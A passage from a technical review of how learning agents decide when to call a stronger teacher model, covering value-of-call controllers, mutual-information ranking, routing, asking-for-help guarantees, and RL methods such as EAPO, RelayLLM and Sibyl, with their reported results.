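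Δ̂ = Σ_y p̂(y) V(d(y)) − V(a₀),

where p̂(y) is the predicted probability of reply y, d(y) is the action the learner would take after that reply, a₀ is the action without a call, and V is the estimated value.

Suppose the learner is exploring and is about to turn left. It estimates the value of turning left at 0.40 and of going forward at 0.50. The controller predicts that the teacher will reply "go forward" with probability 0.6, "turn left" with probability 0.3, and something unreadable with probability 0.1. The learner would go forward after the first reply and turn left otherwise, for an average value of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.46. The call is therefore worth an estimated 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. Subtracting a margin of 0.02 leaves 0.04, so the controller makes the call at a price of 0.03 but not at 0.05.

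The example also shows a weakness of the method. The reply does not change the learner's value estimates, so advice counts as an improvement only if those estimates already rank the advised action above the one the learner was about to take. Apart from the later reuse of stored advice, the controller assigns value to stopping a poor exploratory move but none to correcting a mistaken estimate, which is where a stronger teacher should help most. Shihab and colleagues describe a second version in which replies do update the learner's beliefs. This version requires the probability of each reply under every hypothesis about the task, which a language model's text does not provide, so they tested it only on a small artificial problem.

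### A separate test for following the advice

Once the controller has paid for a reply, the learner does not have to follow it. Shihab and colleagues call the safety test a certificate. The learner keeps a lower bound L(a) and an upper bound U(a) on the true value of each action a, and follows the advised action a_c only if

L(a_c) ≥ max U(a) − ε,

where the maximum runs over all actions and ε is the largest loss the system tolerates. If the lower bound for going forward is 0.42 and the highest upper bound for any action is 0.60, then going forward can cost at most 0.18, provided that the bounds are correct. A tolerance of 0.25 permits it and a tolerance of 0.1 does not.

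The certificate also affects the decision to call. If it would reject "go forward" in the example above, that reply could no longer improve anything, so the value of the call would fall to zero and the controller would not make the call.

### What the controller gained in BabyAI

The main experiment used two tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows short written instructions. In GoToObj, the learner walks to a named object, and GoToLocal adds other objects as distractions. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each condition had 20 runs of 60 episodes, all from the same partly trained starting point, and the controller could make at most 60 calls per episode. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, and the number of calls per run.

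| Task and rule | Return, 1.5B teacher | Calls | Return, 7B teacher | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj: never call | 0.093 | 0 | 0.093 | 0 |
| GoToObj: always call | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.057 | 3,403 |
| GoToObj: call when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.086 | 557 |
| GoToObj: controller without margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.119 | 144 |
| GoToObj: controller with margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.123 | 82 |
| GoToLocal: never call | 0.124 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
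| GoToLocal: always call | 0.054 | 3,413 | 0.061 | 3,391 |
| GoToLocal: call when uncertain | 0.111 | 585 | 0.111 | 585 |
| GoToLocal: controller without margin | 0.107 | 156 | 0.110 | 163 |
| GoToLocal: controller with margin | 0.116 | 59 | 0.117 | 65 |

On GoToObj, the controller raised the return over never calling by 0.029 with the smaller teacher (95% interval about ±0.016) and by 0.030 with the larger one (about ±0.015), while making only a little over one call per episode. Always calling did worse than never calling on both tasks, because the teacher often named poor actions and the learner followed them at nearly every step. These returns come from training episodes in which the learner could call the teacher, so they measure assisted performance.

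On GoToLocal, the controller brought no gain but still made 59 to 65 calls per run. It must have estimated the value of each call at more than the price plus the margin, so its estimates were too high. The same thing happened in a separate test on a visual task that the learner could already solve alone, where the controller made 90 calls with no benefit. On GoToObj, raising the price reduced the number of calls per episode from 4.2 at a price of zero to 1.5 at 0.005, 0.6 at 0.01 and none at 0.05. But someone has to set that price, and the controller did not detect on its own when a task had no use for the teacher.

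The gain on GoToObj also faded. By the end of a longer run of 500 episodes, the controller's lead over never calling had shrunk to 0.016 ± 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero. The learner explored for longer in that run, so it is not an exact continuation of the main experiment, but the result suggests that the calls gave the learner a head start rather than a lasting advantage.

The certificate did not improve the return either. When Shihab and colleagues replaced half of the teacher's valid replies with plausible wrong actions, the certificate let through about 47% of the wrong advice and 65% of the correct advice. Switching it off raised the return by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and by 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal, because blocking a third of the good advice did more harm than blocking half of the bad advice prevented. With the teacher's normal replies, the certificate made no detectable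 difference.

### Did the timing of the calls matter?

A controller may do better than never calling because it picks the right moments to call, or only because it makes a sensible number of calls. To separate these explanations, Shihab and colleagues compared the controller with two rules that made the same number of calls, one at random steps and the other at the earliest steps. The table gives the controller's return minus that of each alternative, with 95% intervals.

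| Task and teacher | Calls per run | Controller minus random timing | Controller minus early calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5B | 87 | +0.019 ± 0.018 | +0.010 ± 0.018 |
| GoToObj, 7B | 100 | +0.003 ± 0.017 | +0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5B | 60 | −0.014 ± 0.023 | +0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal, 7B | 55 | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

The controller beat random timing in one setting out of four and never beat early calls. The one win is fragile because its interval only just excludes zero. Such a result would not normally remain significant after correction for eight comparisons, although Shihab and colleagues report that it does. An earlier set of runs provides firmer evidence. The advantage in the same setting was 0.024 ± 0.014 and remained significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but the random rule made about 8% fewer calls than the controller in those runs.

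Calling early also beat never calling on GoToObj, by 0.024 with the smaller teacher and 0.027 with the larger one. Most of the controller's gain therefore seems to come from making a modest number of calls on a task where advice helps. Predicting the replies and estimating the value of each resulting decision added little over a fixed schedule.

Timing did seem to matter in Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, but their teacher judged importance from its own well-trained value estimates. The BabyAI controller relies on the estimates of a learner that is still training, which are least reliable when help is most useful, and they were not accurate enough for the method to work. A further experiment supports this explanation by showing that the same controller works when the values are right. On a small artificial task where the true value of each call could be calculated, it gained 0.027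 ± 0.007 over never calling, which closed 47% of the gap to a learner with ideal advice. It made 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 for always calling.

The controller's advantage is that nobody has to tune the number of calls. The early schedule in the comparison copied its budget from the controller. Across five BabyAI tasks, the best fixed budget ranged from 50 to 150 calls, and the controller's return stayed within the margin of error of the best schedule on each task. Shihab and colleagues also chose a single budget on four tasks and used it on the fifth. The resulting return was on average 0.0078 below that of the task's best budget, while the controller's was at most 0.0017 below. When they subtracted a penalty for calls, the controller still did better on average but worse on the two tasks where advice helped least. They give no intervals for these small differences.

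### Why the proven margin allowed no calls

If the true value of every call lies within β of its estimate, the margin β guarantees that the controller never makes a call worth less than its price. This is because the controller calls only when Δ̂ − β ≥ c, and the true value is at least Δ̂ − β. The controller may still miss worthwhile calls, but each would have brought a net gain of less than 2β. The theorem applies to each call separately, so it does not cover the possibility that a call now uses up budget that would be worth more later.

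To find a β that meets the condition, Shihab and colleagues need to know what calls are really worth. They copy the simulator at a chosen moment, continue once with the teacher's reply and once without it, and compare the returns. This comparison is noisy because it uses only a few samples. Their bound on the noise is

H √(2 ln(2n/δ) / J),

where H is the largest possible return, n is the number of situations sampled, J is the number of independent samples in each, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 48 situations, three samples in each, a 10% chance of failure and a largest return of 1, the formula gives 2.14, which matches the reported margin. No call can be worth more than 1 on this scale, so a margin of 2.14 rules out every call. The controller with the proven margin behaved exactly like a learner without a teacher.

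The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 137,000 samples in each situation.

The controller in the experiments therefore used a working margin of about 0.002. The theorem does not apply to this margin, because it reflects only the typical gap between the estimates and the sampled values and leaves out the bound on noise. In one check, the margin covered the error in 97% of situations, but in more than half of them the teacher named the action the learner already preferred, so there was no error to cover. A larger check found that the margin covered the error in only 47% of situations where the estimated value of a call was positive, against a target of 90%. Calibrating the margin separately for those situations raised coverage to 85%, with no detectable effect on the return.

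### Ranking decisions by where they lead

The BabyAI controller depends on having a value for every action. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, rank decisions from repeated attempts instead. The agent tries the same task eight times. Wherever several attempts reach the same situation and then take different actions, the method asks whether those actions led to different endings. The score is the mutual information between the action A and the final outcome O,

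I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. It states how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the ending.

Suppose four of the eight attempts choose action X at some point and the other four choose Y. If all eight end with the same wrong answer, the mutual information score is zero, because the choice made no difference. If the X attempts all end with one wrong answer and the Y attempts with another, the score is 1 bit. A measure of disagreement between actions gives 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the choice affected the answer. A score based on success gives zero in both cases, because every attempt failed. The mutual information score can therefore rank decisions even when every attempt in the group fails.

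It also misses some cases. If all eight attempts make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to score. An action counts only if it appears in at least two attempts, and one that the agent takes 10% of the time has only a 19% chance of doing so.

Liu and colleagues used these scores to choose which decisions to show the teacher, Claude Opus 4.6. In a single call, the teacher read the highest-scoring decisions from up to 50 training tasks and wrote a short rule. The agent's weights stayed fixed. If the agent failed at test time in the way the rule was meant to prevent, it received the rule as text for a second attempt.

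Mutual information did best in an early comparison, raising accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points across eight combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing decisions at random raised it by 8.2 points, the success-based score by 6.9 and disagreement by 6.8. In a wider comparison, which used the final version of the method on 16 combinations, all four ways of choosing gained between 6.6 and 7.6 points, with no reliable difference between them. Liu and colleagues explain that the teacher sees many decisions together, so if one kind of mistake dominates a benchmark, almost any selection will reveal it.

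Timing should matter more when each call has to fix one particular task. Liu and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They sent the same failing tasks to the teacher under both the mutual-information and disagreement rules, varying only the decision it was asked to correct. Across three models, choosing the decision by mutual information fixed 24 of 138 tasks, and choosing it by disagreement fixed 14. These numbers are small, and the difference largely disappears in the full results on four benchmarks. Mutual information scored higher than disagreement in seven of 16 combinations, lower in eight and the same in one, with averages of 56.3% and 55.9%. SynAct's reported lead in 15 of 16 combinations includes a version that also had the learned rule in its prompt, which the competing methods lacked.

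### Choosing the kind of help task by task

A system may also have to choose between kinds of help. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds on nine benchmarks in about 720,000 attempts. These included written instructions (skills), software that returns error messages and lets the agent retry, a larger computing budget and a stronger model. All weights stayed fixed, so the study measures the effect of help during use rather than during training, but it is a large test of whether choosing the kind of help for each task is worthwhile.

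Two routers that chose an option for each task scored five to six points below a single fixed configuration. The fixed configuration, which combined one set of instructions with error feedback, reached 45.3% accuracy across all kinds of task. The router that chose from the text of the task reached 39.4%, and the one that first predicted the type of failure reached 40.1%. Better choices could have added about four points to the fixed configuration's score, since an oracle that picked the best option for each task from one set of attempts scored 49.2% on the other attempts.

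The value of a call is hard to estimate partly because most failures show no obvious sign. Jin and colleagues let a small model with error feedback hand a task to a stronger model when its attempt ended in a visible error, a refusal to answer or an overlong answer. This added only about one point, because 89% of the small model's remaining failures showed none of these signs. When failures were known, the agent's behaviour helped predict which ones error feedback would repair. The prediction scored 0.945, compared with 0.796 from knowing only the benchmark, where 0.5 is chance. But adding feedback only after a failure reached 42.1%, hardly more than the 41.6% from using it every time, and took 68% more tokens because the first attempt had to run before the second could start.

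Both obstacles are smaller during training with verifiable rewards, because the automatic check catches every wrong final answer and GRPO already generates the first attempts. Predicting which kind of help would repair a failure might therefore help more in training than it did here, although Jin and colleagues did not test that.

Choosing a model once for a whole benchmark worked much better. This method runs the small model and a stronger one on 20 tasks with known answers, then uses the stronger model for the benchmark only if it scored higher. It reached 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for always using GPT-5.6-sol, and cost 36% less. Zhang and colleagues' gate on teacher solvability also got its small benefit from pooling results over similar tasks. A group of tasks gives a more reliable estimate than a single task, but it cannot show which step of a task needs help.

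### What a guarantee on asking assumes

Some theoretical work limits how often a learner has to ask for help, rather than estimating what each answer is worth. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must act at each of T steps, where any action carries some risk of irreparable harm. The agent never observes these risks, but it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without catastrophe, minus its own.

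They first prove that if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls towards zero as T grows, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into sections, where asking in one gives no information about the others. For example, with 100 sections, 10,000 steps and at most 0.5 percentage points of added risk per wrong action, an agent that asks only ten times has to guess in at least 90 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Each error adds little risk, but together they typically leave the agent with a chance of survival well below one in 10,000.

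A guarantee therefore needs further assumptions, and Plaut and colleagues make four:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, always choosing the same action in the same situation.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, borrowing the mentor's action from situation x′ for use in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. They call this local generalization.
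- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's.
- This class is simple enough to learn. Either it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes a learner needs to make even if an opponent picks the situations, or it has a finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, and the situations come from distributions that do not concentrate too heavily on a few points.

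Under these assumptions, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. The algorithm learns the mentor's policy by asking at random with a small probability. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the action it now proposes. Because this second rule tests for unfamiliarity, it can trigger calls that don't change the action. Such calls are reasonable when one mistake may be irreparable, but harder to justify in a training run where a failed rollout wastes only some computation and the next one starts afresh.

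The guarantee is also slow to take effect. The number of calls grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation, so the rate of asking falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps reduce the rate to 10% of its starting level with one dimension, but only to 72% with ten. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the bound would be almost useless for predicting how soon such a learner could stop asking.

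A language-model teacher with fixed weights satisfies the first assumption only if it also gives the same answer each time, which random sampling does not ensure. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it is weak if the teacher often fails. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions affect later situations and some actions cannot be undone. The number of calls and the total regret again grow more slowly than the number of steps, provided that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states.

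## Training the learner to decide when to ask

Shihab and colleagues' controller is separate from the learner and decides when the learner calls the teacher. The alternative is to make asking one of the learner's own actions and train it by reinforcement learning along with the learner's reasoning. This removes the need to estimate the value of each call in advance, because the learner learns from the rewards which calls are worth making. But it works only if needless calls lower the reward, and the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

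### How asking becomes an action

A learner working on a problem normally has two options at each point: continue reasoning or give its final answer. Developers add a third option, asking for help, by describing a request format in the prompt or training the learner on examples of it. When the learner writes a request, the program pauses the learner, sends the request to the teacher, inserts the reply into the text and lets the learner continue. The update treats the request's tokens like any others the learner wrote. If rollouts that contain a request do better than the rest of their group, the learner becomes more likely to ask in similar situations. *Learning to Seek Help* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's reply out of the update because the learner did not write it.

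If the learner is rewarded only for correct answers, asking the teacher raises its expected reward whenever help makes success even slightly more likely. Suppose the learner solves an easy problem 90% of the time alone and 95% with a call, and a hard problem 5% of the time alone and 60% with a call. The best policy is to ask every time. If each call subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the expected reward is 0.90 alone and 0.85 with a call on the easy problem, and 0.05 alone and 0.50 with a call on the hard one. The best policy is then to ask only about the hard problem. Without this penalty, GRPO gives no signal on a problem that the learner solves every time with or without help, so a needless habit of asking can persist.

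Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, make the same objection about tool calls. A single reward for a whole rollout does not show which call helped, and it does not penalize unnecessary calls. Their method trains a second network on the model's own rollouts to recognize when the model's knowledge is sufficient. On questions a 7B model could answer from memory, the model trained this way used tools 53% less often than one trained on the outcome alone, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes a reward for each individual request. Models trained with it on database tasks also became better at deciding when to ask in software engineering, and vice versa, although the help came from humans instead of a stronger model.

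Language models tend to ask for help too often even before such training. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them use an expert's answer instead of their own. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, but the model lost points for consulting the expert. At the highest penalty for waiting, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own would have earned zero. Depending on the model, they still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. The expert's accuracy also had little effect on how often they asked. When consulting carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage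 points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6.

Fine-tuning reduced the points lost through poor decisions about asking by 59% to 87% on new questions within the range of costs used in training. It also made the models less consistent, as they more often made different choices in situations where asking had the same expected score. In a separate test, You et al. replaced the models' own decisions with an external rule that compared expected scores, and this gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The rule did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence on the particular question. This is a good reason to keep the decision outside the learner when the cost of asking and the teacher's accuracy are known. The case is weaker for long tasks, where the need for help arises partway through and depends on what the learner has already done.

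A learner can also end up asking too little. If it never writes a valid request, it never receives a reply and cannot learn that asking helps. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever asked, even about questions it could not answer, and its few requests were often malformed or incoherent. After training, it performed about as well as it did without a teacher. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such a learner needs supervised training in how to write requests before reinforcement learning begins.

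### EAPO: free calls whose replies disappear

*EAPO* (Expert-Assisted Policy Optimization; Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses calls only as a training aid. The learner, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trains on mathematics problems and can ask three copies of a teacher, QwQ-32B, for help. The prompt allows ten questions per problem, and the learner can send up to three at once. It can send the whole problem, split it into parts, or ask the teacher to check a result. At test time, the prompt does not mention the teacher and the learner works alone.

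The reward depends only on the final answer. A rollout earns the answer's score if that score is above zero, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and zero otherwise. Song and colleagues write that they introduce a penalty on consultation, but their reward formula contains none. The training schedule discourages asking by making replies less available over time. At training step s, the program keeps each reply with probability 1/s and otherwise treats it as unavailable, so the learner receives every reply at step 1 but only about one in a hundred at step 100. The program also gradually lowers the limit on turns per problem to the limit used in tests.

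Working alone, the trained learner averaged 64.07% on three sets of competition problems. The same model averaged 59.16% after reinforcement learning without a teacher and 42.53% before any training. About 60% of the gain over training without a teacher came from one set, AIMO 2025, where the score rose from 55.22% to 64.17%. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it rose by about three points each. With Qwen3-8B as the learner, the average gain was similar, at 4.5 points. The variance that Song and colleagues report for each score measures how much the average score differs from one problem to another. They treat it as a measure of stability, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same gain.

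The size of the gain depended on who answered the questions:

| Source of the replies during training | Average score without help |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 59.16 |
| Copies of the learner's original model | 58.85 |
| Llama, 8B | 60.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B | 61.55 |
| QwQ-32B, one question at a time | 61.79 |
| QwQ-32B, up to three questions at once | 64.07 |

Consulting copies of the learner's original model brought no benefit, so consulting and comparing answers is not enough to explain the gain. The replies have to contain something the learner lacks. Llama is about the learner's size but still improved the result slightly, which Song and colleagues attribute to strengths that differ from the learner's.

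They also plot how often the learner calls the teacher. The rate falls substantially during training while accuracy stays stable, which they interpret as a sign that the learner has absorbed the teacher's knowledge. But the schedule would discourage requests even if the learner had absorbed nothing. By step 100, 99% of the teacher's replies never reach the learner, and each request still uses up part of a shrinking allowance of turns. The plot therefore can't show whether the learner needs less help or has learned that asking no longer works.

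Turning the teacher's replies back on late in training would help separate these explanations, because a learner that had learned when to ask would then call the teacher only on problems it could not solve. Song and colleagues state that their learner comes to consult the teacher only on difficult problems, but they illustrate this with sample transcripts instead of call rates by difficulty. They also trained a version with a constant chance of keeping replies. Its call rate would have been informative, but they report only its accuracy.

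That version was part of a comparison of schedules. The middle column of the table adds up each schedule's chance of keeping a reply over 300 steps. If the learner asks equally often throughout, this total is the equivalent number of steps of full help. Song and colleagues intended the 1/s and 2% schedules to have equal totals, which they do over a run of about 300 steps.

| Chance of keeping a reply at step s | Equivalent steps of full help | Average score without help |
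|---|---|---|
| 0 (no teacher) | 0 | 59.16 |
| 1/s² | 1.6 | 59.76 |
| 2% throughout | 6 | 59.65 |
| 1/s | 6.3 | 64.07 |
| 1/√s | 33 | 62.82 |

Under the 1/s schedule, the learner gets half of its help in the first 13 steps. Spreading the same amount evenly over the run gained only half a point over training without a teacher, and giving about five times as much help on a schedule that declined more slowly did slightly worse than 1/s. Early help seems to be the most useful. Still, it is surprising that so little help adds five points by the end of training, and repeated runs would make the result more convincing.

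### RelayLLM: a reward that depends on who can solve the problem

EAPO's learner doesn't need to be good at asking for help after training. If a learner will keep asking in use, it must keep getting replies, and something else has to discourage needless calls. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the learner for text the teacher writes and gives it a bonus for independence. The learner writes a command containing a number n, the teacher continues the solution for n tokens, and the learner takes over again. The learners are Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher is Qwen3-8B.

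Training starts with a supervised warm-up, because the learner would not produce the command on its own. Huang and colleagues take solutions written by the learner and insert commands at random positions, with requested lengths from one token to several thousand. This teaches the learner how to write a command but not when to use it. They then have the teacher attempt each training problem ten times and keep only the problems it solves at least half the time.

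The GRPO stage follows. Its reward depends on how the whole group of rollouts does on a problem and on ρ, the share of a rollout's tokens that the teacher wrote:

- **Solvable alone.** At least one rollout is correct without a call. Correct rollouts earn 1.5 without a call and 1 − ρ with one, and wrong rollouts earn 0.
- **Solvable only with the teacher.** Every correct rollout contains a call. These rollouts earn 1 − ρ, and rollouts without a call earn −1.
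- **Solvable by neither.** No rollout is correct. Rollouts with a call earn ρ, and the others earn 0.

Suppose that one of eight rollouts is correct without a call, three are correct with 1% of their text from the teacher, and four are wrong. Their rewards are 1.5, 0.99 and 0, which GRPO converts into advantages of about 1.62, 0.74 and −0.96. Training then reinforces all four correct rollouts, but the independent one more than twice as strongly as each assisted one. Huang and colleagues also tested a simpler reward of 1 − ρ for every correct answer and −ρ for every wrong one. If the wrong rollouts contained no calls, this reward would give the independent and assisted successes advantages of about 1.02 and 0.99, so training would barely favour working alone.

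The small penalty has much more effect when every rollout is correct. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and four of them contain 1% teacher text. Those four get a reward of 0.99 and the others get 1. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 for the rollouts with teacher text and +1 for the rest. Even a small penalty can therefore teach the learner to stop asking for help on problems it has mastered.

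The same arithmetic amplifies the reward for asking when every rollout fails. Because that reward equals ρ, it also favours longer requests on problems where the help didn't work. The 1.7B learner was still more accurate with this reward, averaging 49.52% on six mathematics benchmarks compared with 47.56% without it. The teacher wrote 1.07% of the text with the reward and 0.65% without it.

When Huang and colleagues removed the bonus for independent success by lowering its reward from 1.5 to 1, the teacher's share rose to 4.10% while accuracy hardly changed, at 49.34%. Most of the additional teacher text was evidently unnecessary. But the simpler reward also has no bonus, and the learner trained with it scored 49.30% with a teacher share of only 0.43%. The bonus seems to be necessary mainly because the other two cases in the more complicated reward push the learner to ask. Compared with the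 simpler reward, the more complicated one raised accuracy by 0.2 points for the 1.7B learner and 0.8 points for the 0.6B learner. It also more than doubled the teacher's share for the 1.7B learner.

These percentages count only the text the teacher writes, not the solution so far, which it also has to read. A learner trained to request 500 tokens every time got more help and reached a higher accuracy of 51.17%, with the teacher writing 5.37% of the text.

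Huang and colleagues also tested the 1.7B learners with the command blocked. The easier benchmarks in the table are the four other than AIME.

| Training | Easier benchmarks, with teacher | Easier benchmarks, alone | AIME, with teacher | AIME, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a teacher | – | 59.51 | – | 13.18 |
| Simpler reward | 66.03 | 61.12 | 15.84 | 13.13 |
| Three-case reward | 66.78 | 60.26 | 15.00 | 11.93 |

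With the six benchmarks weighted equally, the unaided averages are 44.1% for GRPO, 45.1% for the simpler reward and 44.2% for the three-case reward. Both RelayLLM learners were more than five points ahead of GRPO with the teacher available, but they are only 1.1 and 0.1 points ahead without it. Differences in training data may explain even these small leads, since the GRPO learner trained on all the problems and the others only on those the teacher could usually solve.

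Scores measured with the command blocked may somewhat understate what the learner can do. When Huang and colleagues replaced the teacher with a model no stronger than the learner, accuracy was higher than with the command blocked. Some of the loss may therefore come from interrupting its habit of asking rather than from the learner's lack of knowledge.

### Sibyl: finding the steps where one action decides the outcome

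A learner solving a mathematics problem can ask for help at many points and can usually recover from a poor choice, but in longer tasks one wrong action can spoil everything that follows. *Sibyl* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B as learners on two benchmarks of these longer tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks described in text, and in WebShop, it has to buy a suitable product from a simulated online shop. The teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, supplies one action per call, and the learner then resumes control.

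In the first stage, the learner cannot call the teacher during a task. The teacher instead writes short lessons about some of the learner's early attempts and provides successful actions for it to imitate. The learner then trains alone with reinforcement learning.

The second stage looks for steps at which a call would have saved a failed attempt:

1. The learner attempts the training tasks alone, and the program records its failures.
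2. At up to three steps in each failed attempt, the teacher names the action it would take.
3. If this differs from the learner's action, the program restores the same situation, carries out the teacher's action and lets the learner finish the task alone.
4. If the new attempt succeeds, the step becomes a training example in which the correct action is to ask.

Fang and colleagues call these steps decisive disagreements. They fine-tune the learner on these steps and on successful attempts without calls, so that it learns to ask for help without forgetting how to act alone.

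The search resembles Shihab and colleagues' comparison of copied simulator states, but makes only one new attempt per step. Because the learner samples its later actions, that attempt might succeed by chance, whatever the teacher suggested. If the learner had a 20% chance of finishing from that point anyway, one in five useless suggestions would appear to have caused a success. Replaying the learner's original action from the same point would reveal many of these cases, but the method does not include this control.

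The third stage is reinforcement learning with calls available, and it accounts for most of what Sibyl spends on the teacher during training. To judge individual calls, the program groups rollouts of the same task that reached the same situation, meaning the same observation and the same available actions. Each call receives the credit

A = A_rollout + 0.5 A_state + 0.25 A_call.

A_rollout is the rollout's reward minus the average reward for all rollouts of the task. A_state is the same reward minus the average for rollouts that passed through the same situation. A_call is the average reward of rollouts that asked in that situation minus the average reward of those that acted alone. A_call is zero for the learner's own actions and whenever either group has no rollouts.

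Suppose that five of eight rollouts succeed and four of the eight pass through the same situation. Two of these four ask the teacher and both succeed, while the other two act alone and one succeeds. For each call, A_rollout is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, A_state is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and A_call is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total credit of 0.625. The independent action that led to success gets somewhat less, 0.5, because asking worked more often here.

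This comparison is more informative than the outcome of a single rollout, but it can still mislead, because two rollouts may show the same observation even though only one has completed half the task. The credit also includes no penalty for calling. If the learner would succeed either way, A_call is zero and a needless call receives the same credit as an independent action. Fang and colleagues state their goal as success minus the cost of calls, but the training rule optimizes it only indirectly.

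The table follows the 0.6B learner through one training run.

| Stage | ALFWorld success | Steps delegated | WebShop success | Steps delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| After the first stage | 90.0% | 0% | 60.8% | 0% |
| After the third stage | 94.3% | 7.7% | 80.2% | 64.8% |

On ALFWorld, most of the improvement came before the learner could ask for help. The later stages added 4.3 points, or six of the 140 test tasks. The full method averaged 95.2% over three runs.

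Fang and colleagues also compared the learned calls with random ones. Random calls improved only modestly on the first stage, while the final learner did substantially better at nearly the same call rate. This supports the idea that it learned when to ask. But the random calls appear to have been tested with the first-stage learner, and the final learner had trained for another 160 updates. Giving the final learner the same number of calls at random steps would isolate the effect of timing.

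The final learner was not tested with calls disabled on the full set of tasks. It was compared with and without the teacher in only four selected cases, and in all four it failed alone and succeeded with help. In one, the learner was about to buy a bath mitt without choosing the required colour, and the teacher selected the colour first. These cases show that a single action can turn a failure into a success, but not how often the learner needs help or how much it has learned from the teacher's guidance.

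A baseline from the same experiments that made no calls gives some idea of what the calls add. This 0.6B learner imitated the teacher's attempts and then trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. It succeeded on 80.6% of WebShop tasks, while Sibyl succeeded on 80.4% with an average of 3.9 calls per task. On ALFWorld, the baseline succeeded on 91.7% of tasks, and Sibyl succeeded on 95.2% with 0.8 calls per task.

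It is hard to see why the small learner needed the teacher so often on WebShop, since the teacher alone completed only 46.4% of the tasks, fewer than the learner could already complete after its first stage. This looks like the overuse to be expected when calls carry no penalty. However, the 1.7B learner, trained under the same rule, delegated only 3.1% of its steps and succeeded on 84.6% of tasks. It averaged 0.2 calls per task, so at least about four in five tasks involved no call, and it must have achieved most of its successes without help.

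### How asking changes with the strength of learner and teacher

The difference between Sibyl's two learners suggests that a more capable learner asks less. Zeng and colleagues studied this directly, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion as learners. The learners answer factual questions, some of which take several steps. Each question contains private details that the learner should keep from the teacher. For example, it may have to find where a film's director comes from without revealing that the film is the user's favourite.

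A correct answer earns one point. The learner loses points for revealing private information, for making requests so vague that the teacher has to ask for clarification, and for asking at all. The penalty for asking depends on whether the learner can answer the question without help. If it can, the penalty is 1 no matter how many calls it makes. If it can't, the penalty for n calls is n/n_max, where n_max is the largest number allowed. With a limit of four, for example, the penalty for two calls is 0.5 if the learner needs help and 1 if it doesn't. A weight then scales the penalty relative to the reward for accuracy.

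The Qwen learners learned to ask less often on easy questions than on hard ones, by 57.5% for the 4B model and 50.7% for the 8B model. The stronger learner also asked slightly less overall. Compared with sending every question to the teacher, the 4B model made 0.11 fewer calls per question and the 8B model 0.15 fewer. The 8B model still made about 0.85 calls per question, which is understandable because it answered only 26% of the questions correctly by itself. With the teacher, Qwen3-235B, it reached 43%.

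The 3B Llama model made 0.14 more calls per question than Qwen3-8B. Size is only part of the reason, because the Llama models in general relied more on the teacher. Zeng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made them underconfident, so they stopped attempting questions they could have answered and never learned that they could. This explanation was not tested, but any learner that can ask before trying faces this risk. In GRPO with a failure trigger, as in Nath and colleagues' Guide, the learner always makes its own attempts first.

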